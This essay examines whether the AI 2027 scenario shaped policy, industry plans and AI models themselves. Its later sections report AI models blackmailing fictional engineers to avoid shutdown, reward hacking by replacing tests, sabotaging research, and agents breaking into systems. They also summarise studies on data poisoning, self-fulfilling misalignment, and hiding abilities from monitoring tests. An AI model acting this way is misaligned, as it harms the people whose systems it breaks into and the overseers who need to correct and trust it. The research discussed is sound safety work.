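The best-known reader is JD Vance. The New York Times columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo for his podcast in May 2025, and the Times published the transcript on 15 May as *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025). Vance was a guest on the same podcast the following week, and RealClearReligion listed his episode on 21 May as *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (2025). Vance told Douthat that he had read "the paper of the guy that you had on" but had not listened to the episode. He didn't name the paper, but he almost certainly meant AI 2027.

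Douthat then asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might carry on and Americans could then find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." In terms of the game, his answer seems to depend on how large q is, which suggests he didn't think racing was best whatever China did. That may be reading too much precision into one answer on a podcast.

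Vance had read the scenario and could discuss it, but nothing public shows that it changed any of his decisions. He already held strong views on both subjects before it came out. In February 2025 he told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill AI, as Adamson and Madhani (2025) reported in *JD Vance says AI is 'on par with the invention of the steam engine'*. ChinaTalk's *Vance on China Econ and AI*, written while he was a candidate for vice-president, describes him as treating factory jobs and military hardware as parts of a single national security programme. His "I don't know" to Douthat was softer than the Paris speech would suggest, but Douthat was asking about an emergency, while the speech was about ordinary regulation.

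Congressional staff have played the AI Futures Project's tabletop exercise, which counts as using the scenario. The project has not published what the staff did afterwards.

It is easy to read too much into the evidence from Congress. On 25 June 2025, less than three months after AI 2027 appeared, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing that resembled the scenario in places. According to the transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), the chairman announced "a new Cold War" with AI at its centre. The senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, played a clip from *The Matrix* to illustrate a rogue AI army and said he was drafting a bill to require AGI to be aligned with human values. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who now works for an advocacy group, the AI Policy Network, testified that America was in two races. One was against China, for commercial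 and military advantage, and the other was "humanity against time", to deal with superintelligence before people lost control of it. Beall wanted the US to win the first race, but also to consider a narrow dialogue with China if uncontrollable AI looked imminent.

Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* reports that Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, also asked at the hearing about the risks of AI automating AI research, which drives the plot of AI 2027. Seth Moulton, a Democrat, proposed an agreement like the Geneva Conventions to limit the most extreme uses of AI.

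The committee had sources other than AI 2027 for these ideas. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told it in written testimony that powerful AI could be buildable by late 2026 or early 2027 and that the US could win the race to build it, but that winning would not be enough without safety (Clark, 2025). Anthropic had already given the White House the same dates in March 2025, a month before AI 2027 came out. Lawmakers could therefore have raised the scenario's themes because they had read it or because they had listened to Anthropic.

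Events seem to have moved Congress more than AI 2027 did. At a House roundtable in April 2026, the Republican Eli Crane asked whether the AI race might mean "engineering our own destruction". AP's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) reports that many attendees were worried about Mythos, a new Anthropic model with unusual hacking abilities. That September, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and warned publicly that AI companies were building systems they would not be able to control. Dozens of lawmakers were soon promoting proposals to regulate AI. One policy adviser, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, said it was the first time most politicians had heard from a researcher. AI 2027 had been out for seventeen months by then, and Kokotajlo is also a former researcher at a leading laboratory, so if the adviser is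 even roughly right, the scenario had not reached most of Congress.

Kokotajlo has since put his case to lawmakers himself, testifying by video to New York City Council in October 2026 about the danger of an AI arms race, according to Dugan, in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*. The South Korean news site OhmyNews, in *"AI 인류 장악 확률 33%"*, quotes him as saying that the companies really are racing towards superintelligence. He based this on what he saw at OpenAI and what friends there and at Anthropic tell him, so he was testifying partly as a witness and not only as a forecaster. His testimony did not prompt the council's bills to protect whistleblowers and create a city-run "kill switch" for AI, which were already under consideration, but it might affect how members vote on them.

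No Chinese official appears to have commented publicly on AI 2027. Officials could easily know about it, since Chinese news sites have covered later changes to its predicted dates. Their silence is little evidence either way, because governments seldom announce which foreign forecasts their planners read. The forecast could start a race only if China reacted to it or to something the US did because of it, and there is no public evidence of either reaction.

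### A warning about losing control, or about losing to China

The blogger who compared AI 2027 to an OpenAI business plan also argues that most readers take it as a warning about China. On this view, Vance's answer shows that the scenario failed in its main purpose. He had read a story in which an AI race kills nearly everyone, but when Douthat asked about a pause, he worried about Beijing. The blogger blames the plot, because a contest with a Chinese company supplies most of the drama and the only AI that turns out safe is American, so an official can treat making AI safe and beating China as the same goal.

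Other officials have done the same independently of AI 2027. Sanger and Volz report in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers* that a journalist asked President Trump in September 2026 whether he was concerned about AI causing human extinction. He said no, and that he was concerned about what would happen "if we don't win AI". The 2025 hearing took loss of control unusually seriously, but in *Congress Asks Better Questions* Zvi still found it far too preoccupied with beating China.

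Defenders of AI 2027 reply that the plot presents racing as more dangerous than pausing, since China keeps racing in both endings and America survives only in the one where it slows down.

This reply is correct but incomplete, because the slowdown works only because OpenBrain has a lead it can give up. A careful reader could reasonably conclude that the US should first get as far ahead of China as possible.

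The other reply is that race policy is older than the scenario, and the dates bear this out.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2017 | China's government sets a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030 |
| October 2022 | The US restricts sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China |
| November 2024 | A commission that advises Congress on China recommends a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI |
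| January 2025 | Trump orders officials to write a plan for American dominance in AI within 180 days |
| **April 2025** | **Kokotajlo and colleagues publish AI 2027** |
| July 2025 | The White House publishes the plan under the title *Winning the Race* |
| November 2025 | Trump launches the Genesis Mission, which applies AI to science, and compares its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project |
| December 2025 | Trump agrees to let Nvidia sell China its H200 chip, which earlier rules had barred |
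| November 2026 | The US restricts Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips abroad |

Trump ordered the July 2025 plan in January, before AI 2027 was published, although the plan otherwise looks like the best candidate for a policy the scenario influenced. The December decision to sell better chips to China is the opposite of what a reader frightened by the scenario's arms race would want. The scenario could still have had a smaller effect, such as leading officials to pursue an existing policy with more conviction, but the US had already chosen to race, and had said so, before anyone could read it.

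Given that background, one defender thinks it remarkable that Vance did not dismiss a pause outright. The critic answers that officials who have to choose between pausing and beating China will always choose beating China. The defender seems right about where the policy came from. The critic's point is about what a warning can achieve once the policy exists, and the evidence on this is little more than one interview.

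### The missile gap

The "missile gap" of 1957 to 1961 is a better test of whether a forecast can feed an arms race, because historians now know the true number of missiles. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched the satellite Sputnik that October. A year after the missile test, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets could have 100 such missiles about a year after deploying the first ones, and 500 within two or three years, around 1961 or 1962. The columnist Joseph Alsop predicted 1,000 Soviet missiles against 70 American ones in 1961. John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his presidential campaign. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages.

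In 1961 the Soviet Union had about four intercontinental missiles ready to launch, fewer than the United States. American spy satellites began returning photographs in August 1960, and by September 1961 US intelligence agencies had cut their estimate of the Soviet total to between 10 and 25.

Kennedy sped up the Minuteman and Polaris missile programmes within weeks of taking office. By 1967 the US had 1,054 intercontinental missiles on land and 656 missiles on submarines. The Soviets built quickly too, and had well over 1,000 intercontinental missiles by 1970.

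Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, described the connection in a 1967 speech. When he took office, he had no evidence that the Soviets planned to build as many missiles as they could, but he felt he had to insure against the possibility. He said that with better information the US would not have needed such a large arsenal, and that the Soviet build-up was partly a reaction to the American one. McNamara helped make the decision, so his account is evidence that a forecast changed it, and no comparable evidence exists for AI 2027.

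McNamara's account is incomplete. In February 1961 he told reporters that there was no missile gap, and the White House disowned the remark. Much of the build-up therefore went ahead after the people in charge had stopped believing the original estimate. By then the air force, the manufacturers and a president who had campaigned on the programmes all supported them. The Soviets would surely have built more than four missiles whatever the Americans did. But they did eventually reach the 500 missiles predicted in the 1958 estimate, several years late and partly because of how the US had responded to it.

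The 1958 estimate came from official agencies whose job was to inform the defence budget, so it could influence decisions much more directly than a story on a nonprofit's website. But the US could use satellites to count launch sites, and no equivalent check exists for AI. Satellite photographs can show a datacentre, but not what is being trained there. A mistaken belief that China was about to overtake the US in AI might therefore last longer than the belief in a missile gap did.

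### Talks between the US and China in 2026

In 2026, however, the US and China also took some steps toward cooperation on AI. At a summit in Beijing in May, they agreed to hold new talks on AI safety, as Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, they set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' statements, which match closely except that the American one uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI.

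The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that the channel would let either country promptly warn the other of a serious incident. He also expected the two sides to share ways of testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). A warning channel makes one government less likely to mistake the other's accident for an attack. Shared testing could be more relevant to the race, since it might let each country see whether the other was being careful.

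Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The promise is informal, and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that it appeared in no written statement after the talks. The Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), does report that Xi called for AI to remain under human control.

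The United States and China are talking about accidents, but none of this limits how fast either develops AI, and it falls far short of the treaty that the AI Futures Project later proposed in AI 2040. Bessent said that the military agreement had nothing to do with competition and that American laboratories had to keep their lead. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, his government had tightened its rules on remote access to chips. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Bessent also said that China was ordering few of the H200 chips it could buy because it was trying to build its own. As in the game, American restrictions give China a reason to make its own chips, and China's progress gives Americans a reason for further restrictions.

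No report of the talks appears to connect them with AI 2027 or any other scenario. Journalists cite actual events instead. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* mentions the nearly 700 agents, built with OpenAI's models, that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and another OpenAI agent that breached an Australian government health portal. The September announcement also followed weeks of calls for regulation, including from the heads of AI companies. After Coxon's resignation, US senator Chris Van Hollen had asked for urgent talks with China.

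The idea of talks is also older than AI 2027. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva to discuss AI risks in May 2024, and that November Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. It is therefore hard to credit the scenario with the talks, just as it could not have started a race that was already under way.

Officials may still need scenarios to make the new arrangements work. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, told VOA that the two governments would have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, complained to VOA that there were still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war. Working through such scenarios together would help the two governments set that threshold.

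## Effects on AI developers and on the models they train

AI developers could help AI 2027 come true in two ways. They might treat its dates as a schedule and work to meet them. They might also train their models on it, since they train on large amounts of internet text. Some of that text predicts that AIs will deceive people, and a model might learn from it how an AI is supposed to behave.

### How Moore's law became a schedule

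The best-known example of a forecast that became a target comes from the chip industry. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, plotted the number of components on a chip and found that it was doubling every year. He extended the line for ten years, from about 60 components to about 64,000. In a 1997 Scientific American interview, *Gordon E. Moore*, he said the exact numbers had not mattered to him because he mainly wanted to convince people that chips would make electronics cheap. In 1975 he predicted that the doubling time would lengthen to two years.

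Moore also told Scientific American that his law had in one respect become "a self-fulfilling prophecy". Companies knew they had to stay on the curve to remain competitive, so they put in the effort. Intel expected to spend about $2.5 billion on research and development that year. The curve also helped Intel's rivals, and Moore called it the best thing he had ever done for the Japanese chip industry. Each new generation of memory chip held four times as much as the last, and once Japanese companies understood this, they knew what to build next.

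A new generation of chips needs new printing machines, chemicals and test equipment. These come from different suppliers and must all be ready at about the same time. A supplier has no customers if it finishes early and loses customers if it finishes late. In the 1990s an American trade body, the Semiconductor Industry Association, began publishing road maps that listed what each future generation would require and by when. Moore said the road maps were meant to keep the industry exactly on its existing curve, while each company tried to get ahead of it. Every supplier had a reason to follow the schedule as long as it expected the others to.

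Moore's law probably made an existing trend steadier, and perhaps faster, but did not create it. For a decade before the industry had any road maps, chips followed the trend Moore had projected in 1965. Many other technologies, such as solar panels, have become cheaper at a roughly steady rate without a famous law to guide their developers. Moore himself thought the effect was large. Van Gerven's *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* quotes him as saying that the law "almost drove the semiconductor industry rather than just recording its progress".

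A shared target also can't overcome physical limits. Moore warned in 1997 that components were approaching the scale of atoms. Shrinking them became harder and more expensive, and the industry stopped updating the international version of its road map in 2016.

AI 2027 is less useful as a schedule than Moore's law was. An engineer who knew that the next memory chip had to hold four times as much could work out what that required. AI 2027 gives a month for the superhuman coder, but developers cannot work out from it how to build one. METR's trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete is closer to Moore's law, because a company can test its own model against the trend to see whether the company has fallen behind. The trend would exist without AI 2027, though the scenario has made more people aware of it.

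### OpenAI's dated goals

In October 2025, six months after AI 2027 came out, OpenAI announced two goals that resemble its plot. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, said it planned to have an AI with the abilities of a research intern by September 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* reports that the goal for March 2028 was an autonomous AI researcher that could run its own projects. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that the intern would run on hundreds of thousands of chips. In the same post, reproduced in timkellogg.me's *Bluesky Thread* (2025), he added that OpenAI "may totally fail at this goal" but that the public should know about it.

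OpenAI wanted to automate research long before AI 2027 came out. The Information wrote that an automated AI researcher had been the "holy grail" for companies like OpenAI "for quite a while". In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher. It gave the team four years, until mid-2027, to solve the main technical problems of aligning a superintelligence, but dissolved it in May 2024. The team's goal was to automate safety research, but an AI that could do that could probably do much other AI research as well.

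Kokotajlo was working at OpenAI when it announced that team. Any influence between the company's plans and AI 2027 probably went mostly from the company to the scenario. Kokotajlo had seen what OpenAI wanted to build, and he and his colleagues wrote a story about a company that builds it.

AI 2027 could still have influenced OpenAI's dates, but they don't match the scenario's. The scenario's superhuman AI researcher arrives in August 2027, seven months before OpenAI's target. OpenAI's milestone also sounds easier, because its researcher has to run projects independently but not outperform the best humans. If OpenAI had adopted the scenario's schedule, it would presumably have chosen an earlier date. AI 2027 may have made it easier for OpenAI to discuss such a goal in public without sounding absurd, but only the company's internal records could show that.

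OpenAI's own announcement is more likely than AI 2027 to bring about what it predicts, because OpenAI controls the money and staff needed to make it happen. Once OpenAI's managers have announced a date, employees can guess which projects will get chips, and rival companies know what date they have to beat. Missing the date would embarrass OpenAI in front of investors and recruits.

The announcement also gave OpenAI a reason to define its goals generously. In September 2026 the company said it had reached the first goal, an automated research intern. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026) reports that OpenAI described the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That may well be a fair description of an intern, but OpenAI set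 the target, defined it and judged whether it had succeeded. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict.

Companies and outside forecasters can also mislead each other. A forecaster may treat OpenAI's goal as inside information about when AI will automate research, while people at OpenAI treat the forecaster's date as evidence that their goal is realistic. Their dates will then agree, but the agreement is only weak evidence of when the technology will arrive.

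### Recruits and calls to slow down

A warning about AI can persuade people to build it. Eliezer Yudkowsky has spent decades warning that AGI could kill everyone, but Sam Altman thought Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up its development. In a February 2023 post, linked in the forum thread *Examples of self-fulfilling prophecies in AI alignment*, Altman said that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind find funding when few people took the idea seriously, and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman co-founded OpenAI, so he was in a position to know, though he may also have been teasing a critic.

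AI 2027 could influence career choices. An engineer who expects superhuman coders in 2027 may join an AI company now instead of starting a five-year doctorate that would finish too late. Another may leave such a company or move to its safety team. Nobody appears to have counted how many people made these choices because of the scenario. The same thread includes the suggestion, without evidence, that Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* contributed to a race.

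In 2026 some people in the industry called for slower development. Employees signed a letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Both resemble AI 2027's slowdown ending, but people can reach the same conclusion as a scenario independently. Amodei wrote his essay after the agents built with OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, and before the scenario appeared, Anthropic was already predicting powerful AI by early 2027. To show that AI 2027 prompted either appeal, a signatory or Amodei would have to say that it had changed their mind.

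### How a model could learn to misbehave from predictions

Companies train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large collection of text. In post-training, the company trains it on example conversations and rewards good answers until it behaves like a helpful assistant.

To predict text well, a model has to learn how different characters behave, for example that detectives look for clues and villains lie. If most of the powerful AIs in its training text deceive people and resist being shut down, it may learn to expect this of AIs in general. It may then deceive people and resist shutdown itself when a developer tells it that it is an AI.

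For this to happen, the model must act on information from its training data that nobody mentions in the conversation. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues trained models on many descriptions of fictional chatbots, including one called Pangolin that answers in German. Some of the models then answered in German when asked to reply as Pangolin, although their training data contained no examples of Pangolin doing so.

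Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, applied this idea to warnings about AI in March 2025, a month before AI 2027 came out. He gave the worry its usual name, "self-fulfilling misalignment", in his essay *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*. If he is right, publishing a paper that predicts AIs will scheme may make future AIs slightly more likely to scheme. Unlike a bank run, this could happen even if nobody believed the prediction. In Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, Turner said the idea was still "pretty hypothetical". Kokotajlo commented on Turner's post, so he knew about the concern.

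### Anthropic's experiment with documents about cheating

Hu, Wright and colleagues tested the idea at Anthropic in 2025 in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, for instance by changing the program that marks the answers. The researchers used a language model to write two sets of documents about Claude, Anthropic's AI, one in which Claude often reward hacks and one in which it never does. The documents discussed the behaviour but contained no examples of it that a model could copy.

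They then trained several pretrained models further on one set or the other, using about 150 million tokens about a cheating Claude or 92 million about an honest one. In the largest model, training on the cheating set raised the rate of reward hacking from 4.7% to 9.1%, while training on the honest set lowered it to 3.5%. A separate model, Haiku, changed in a similar way, but one fairly large model did not cheat more after training on the cheating set. The most serious form of cheating, trying to replace the tests on a programming task, remained very rare. After light further training, Haiku did this 0.09% of the time if it had been trained on the cheating set and 0.02% if it had been trained on neither set.

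More realistic post-training removed most of the harm. It nearly eliminated attempts to replace the tests and, in all but one version, removed the increase in deception. Slight increases in milder reward hacking remained, some too small to distinguish from chance. However, Hu and colleagues found a sign that post-training can hide a tendency without removing it. They took models that showed very little sign of seeking rewards after post-training and put them in an artificial setting that encouraged cheating. All of them began to cheat more, but those that had earlier been trained on text about a cheating Claude reasoned about rewards much more often.

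The experiment shows that descriptions of an AI's behaviour can change that behaviour. It is weak evidence of how much ordinary internet text does this, because the models were trained on a large number of documents about one named AI, concentrated near the end of their training.

### Pretraining with more or fewer bad AIs

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) provides a closer test because it changes the text that models are trained on from the beginning. Its models have 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), far fewer than the leading commercial models. Each was trained on about 550 billion tokens, and only the material about AI differed between them.

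Tice and colleagues trained one model on ordinary web text. They trained another on web text from which they had removed most discussion of AI, along with text about villainous robots and similar characters. Two more were trained on the ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs faced high-stakes decisions. The AIs behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

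The models then answered 4,174 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned choice. Tice and colleagues based the questions on writing about AI safety, including AI 2027. One question came from the passage in which Agent-4 plans to make its successor loyal to Agent-4. The model has to imagine designing its own successor and choose whether that successor will serve the developers' goals or the model's own.

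The table shows how often each model made the misaligned choice before post-training. The artificial documents covered the situations in the first group of questions but not those in the second.

| What the model read about AI | Situations in the documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about misaligned AIs | 51% | 40% |
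| Extra documents about aligned AIs | 9% | 6% |

Extra documents about misaligned AIs had a small effect that did not spread to other situations. Each question had two answers, so random guessing would give 50%, and these documents moved the average from slightly better than that to about the same. Documents about well-behaved AIs had a much larger effect, which did spread to other situations.

Removing the discussion of AI also helped, which suggests that what the web ordinarily says about AI makes models somewhat worse. But the removed text included every kind of writing about AI, from films to product news, so the result doesn't show how much of the effect came from warnings.

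After identical post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model pretrained on ordinary text still made the misaligned choice 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model whose pretraining included text about good AIs. Surprisingly, the model whose pretraining included extra documents about bad AIs now did better than the one pretrained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has learned a lot about a bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. But in other versions of the experiment, adding documents about bad AIs late in pretraining caused an increase in misaligned choices that persisted after post-training.

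Tice and colleagues tested small models on multiple-choice questions and could afford to train each version only once. They also did not use the long reinforcement learning that companies now use to train models to reason and act as agents. The results are good evidence that training a model on text about AI changes its answers about what an AI would do, but weaker evidence about what a powerful agent would actually do.

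### Whether science fiction taught Claude to blackmail

Anthropic has since blamed this kind of learning for blackmail by its own models. In tests in 2025, models from several companies, including Claude 4, sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether Anthropic's post-training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour. They concluded that the main problem was the narrowness of Claude 4's safety training, nearly all of which used ordinary chats. In their view, when the model had to act as an agent in an unfamiliar crisis, it fell back on what pretraining had taught it to expect of an AI in a dramatic story.

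Part of their evidence was a test in which Claude was more likely to sabotage research if the story gave the AI a name other than Claude, as if its safety training applied mainly to the character called Claude. They also trained a model on documents about Anthropic's written principles for Claude and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. The improvements from such training persisted through later reinforcement learning.

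Anthropic's public statement went further than this evidence. The company said it believed the behaviour came from "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", as quoted in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. But stories about good AIs could reduce blackmail whatever its cause, so their success does not show that stories about bad AIs caused it. Silicon Canals (2026) corrected an article that had presented science fiction as the proven cause, when it was only the explanation the researchers preferred.

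Other kinds of training worked even better. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on conversations in which a person has an ethical dilemma and Claude gives thoughtful advice. About 3 million tokens of these conversations reduced misaligned behaviour to around 1%, matching the effect of 85 million tokens of examples in which an AI resists temptations like those in the tests.

### How easily later training overrides what a model has read

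In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) examined whether such lessons last, using models with up to 110 billion parameters. They invented a world in which an AI chooses crews for trading ships. They trained some models on documents about dispatchers who follow an ethical charter and others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit, using about 190 million tokens for each model. They then trained every model on 8,192 example decisions in which the charter and the profit motive favoured the same crew, so the examples did not show which motive was correct.

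When the two motives later conflicted, models mostly acted on the one described in text they had been trained on. Those trained on text about the charter followed it 90% of the time. When Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured profit, the rate fell to 13%. The model's answers still showed knowledge of the charter and expressed a preference for following rules over making money.

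A small amount of later training can outweigh a large amount of reading, which is partly reassuring for models that have read AI 2027. But the remedy, stories about good AIs, may be just as easy to override. If the later training rewards success however it is achieved, as OpenBrain's does in AI 2027, a model could still describe good behaviour but no longer practise it. Baines and colleagues warn that AI companies may use better methods than theirs.

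The text a model is trained on seems to affect its behaviour most where later training leaves that behaviour undecided. This was true of the first set of shipping examples, and Kutasov and colleagues explain the blackmail the same way. Superintelligent AI would probably face many situations that its developers had not trained it for.

### How much one scenario can matter

The AI 2027 team has responded to the charge that its story could make AI misaligned. AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that post-training influences a model's values far more than pretraining does, and that companies will devote a growing share of their computing power to post-training. For example, the project wrote that Claude 4 mostly behaves like the assistant Anthropic trained it to be, not like the Terminator. It also noted that post-training removed most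 of the reward hacking in Hu and colleagues' experiment.

Claude 4 turned out to be an awkward example, because Kutasov and colleagues later traced its blackmail largely to pretraining. A reader had already suggested, in a comment on the project's post, that a model falls back on characters from its pretraining in situations its post-training did not cover. The project seems right about everyday conversations but too confident about unusual ones.

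Its better argument is that a single scenario is "a drop in the ocean" of text about AI. If AI 2027 is about 50,000 tokens long, it would make up about one part in 11 million of the text that each model in Tice and colleagues' experiment was trained on, and the largest commercial models are trained on much more. The experiment's extra documents about misaligned AIs contained as much text as about 110,000 scenarios of this length, and they raised the rate of misaligned choices by only six percentage points. Summaries, reviews and arguments about AI 2027 add to its share, but even a thousand texts as long as the original would contain less than 1% as much text as those extra documents.

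A text's share of the training data doesn't always determine its effect. In 2025 Alexandra Souly and colleagues found that about 250 documents planted in the training data could make a model produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a particular phrase, and that larger models trained on far more text needed no more documents than small ones. But no other training text contained that phrase, so the models had no other examples of how to respond to it. The result may not apply to AI 2027, because training data contains many other descriptions of how AIs behave.

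The names a text gives its AIs might also matter. Hu and colleagues' documents were about Claude, so Claude could learn that they described it. AI 2027 calls its models Agent-1 to Agent-5, which makes it harder for a real model to recognise itself in them. The AI Futures Project says in a footnote that an AI might identify with the one in the story if the scenario proved eerily accurate, but doubts that the scenario will be that accurate.

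The scenario might also help a model hide its abilities, because it describes the random-noise test that helped to expose Agent-4. For a similar reason, Tice and colleagues think developers may need to remove detailed discussions of AI monitoring from their training data, although they found that adding good examples generally worked better than removing bad ones. Developers can filter training data without asking anyone to stop publishing, and the AI Futures Project also thinks companies should do so if self-fulfilling misalignment proves to be a serious problem.

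No one appears to have tried to measure AI 2027's own effect on models. Researchers would have to train otherwise identical models, some with the scenario and everything written about it and some without, and they would need several of each kind to distinguish a tiny effect from chance. For comparison, each of Tice and colleagues' models took about 20,000 hours of computing on a high-end chip.

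## Warnings that prevent what they predict, and scenarios written to be followed

People who act on a warning and avoid a disaster may conclude that there was never any danger, so the better a self-defeating forecast works, the more mistaken the forecaster looks. If AI 2027 helped persuade governments to slow AI down, and no AI then escaped human control, many readers would remember it as alarmist.

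### The year-2000 computer fault

To save memory, programmers in the 1960s and 1970s often stored years as two digits. Their programs would read the year 2000 as 1900, so a program calculating the age of someone born in 1960 would get minus 60. Peter de Jager, a computer consultant, publicised the problem in a 1993 Computerworld article called *Doomsday 2000*. By the late 1990s, governments and companies were checking and rewriting their software. The research firm Gartner estimated the worldwide cost at $300 billion to $600 billion, and the US Commerce Department put the American share at about $100 billion.

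Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. The Pentagon could not process data from some of its spy satellites for several hours, and slot machines at racetracks in Delaware stopped working. The most serious known failure was in Sheffield, England, where a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. No power grids or banking systems collapsed, and many people decided that the warnings about the year 2000 computer bug had been a false alarm.

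The fault was real, because some systems had failed before anyone repaired them. In 1997 a Michigan grocer sued the supplier of its tills because they crashed when customers paid with cards that expired in 2000. The same year, Chrysler set the clocks at one of its factories forward to the end of 1999 as a test, and the security system stopped anyone from leaving.

It is harder to say whether the repairs were worth the money. Italy, Russia and South Korea started late and spent far less than the US or Britain, yet they had no disasters either. The economist John Quiggin argued in *The Y2K Scare* (2005) that much of the spending was unnecessary, and that waiting to fix whatever broke would have been cheaper for many less important systems. Defenders of the spending answer that the late starters relied less on computers, kept more manual backups, and benefited from repairs that American suppliers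 had already made to software sold around the world.

Countries that did little are the most informative. Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone thinks the danger was equally likely to have been grave or slight. A country that repairs nothing has an 80% chance of serious disruption if the danger was grave and a 5% chance if it was slight. Thorough repairs cut both figures to about 1%. A quiet New Year in a country that made the repairs should leave her estimate that the danger was grave at 50%, because she expected a quiet night either way. If the country repaired nothing, a quiet New Year should lower that estimate to about 17%.

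Every country did some work on the fault, so the evidence is weaker than that. It still suggests that the fault was worth fixing in important systems, that the most frightening predictions were wrong, and that some of the money was wasted.

Even this comparison may not be possible for AI. One country's superintelligence could affect every other country, and a slowdown by the leading companies would also slow the rivals that copy them, so there might be no country or company that ignored the warning and could serve as a comparison. A forecaster could then claim credit for every disaster that doesn't happen. A better way to defend a warning is to demonstrate the fault in controlled conditions before anyone repairs it, as Chrysler's test did. The tests in which AI models blackmailed fictional engineers do this to some extent, though they can't show how a far more capable model would behave.

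### Saffron Huang's criticism of AI 2027

Saffron Huang, who studies the effects of AI on society at Anthropic, thinks that AI 2027 could make its own bad outcomes more likely. She posted her criticism shortly after the scenario came out and discussed it in Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*. Her argument has three premises:

1. Publishing a forecast affects the future, especially when prominent people with good credentials publish it.
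2. A smooth, detailed story makes the future it describes look inevitable.
3. AI 2027 does not show readers where they could act to change the outcome, so it discourages them.

She concluded that authors who hope their scenario won't happen should draw attention to the points where people could prevent it.

Kokotajlo replied to Huang online, and she summarised his answers for Reboot. He said the team did not want a self-fulfilling prophecy but didn't expect to have much influence. They planned to publish a positive vision and policy recommendations later, which he said would make more sense once people understood where AI was heading by default. He also thought there were "no adults in the room", so it was better to start a broad public conversation than to ask a few powerful people to use their connections. Huang thought this made sense but suspected Kokotajlo underrated his influence. She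 asked why the team had not waited and released the forecast and recommendations together.

Publishing a forecast can plainly affect the future, but there is little evidence that AI 2027 has had a large effect on investors, governments or developers. Kokotajlo took this worry more seriously in a later interview, jasmi.news' *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, than in his reply to Huang. He said that AI companies might cite the scenario to raise money or to justify cutting corners on safety, and that this "does keep me up at night a bit". In defence of publishing, he said the companies would find other justifications without it. He also compared staying silent to refusing to tell passengers that their bus is heading for a cliff, for fear that the driver would accelerate.

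Kokotajlo expects the scenario to have little influence, but he also hopes it will start a conversation that changes AI's course. These views are in some tension, though they are consistent if companies learn nothing new from the scenario and the public learns a lot. That is plausible, since companies were raising money for AGI and planning to automate research before the scenario appeared. But Kokotajlo can't count only the good influence, because the same story could lead an official to pause AI development or to race.

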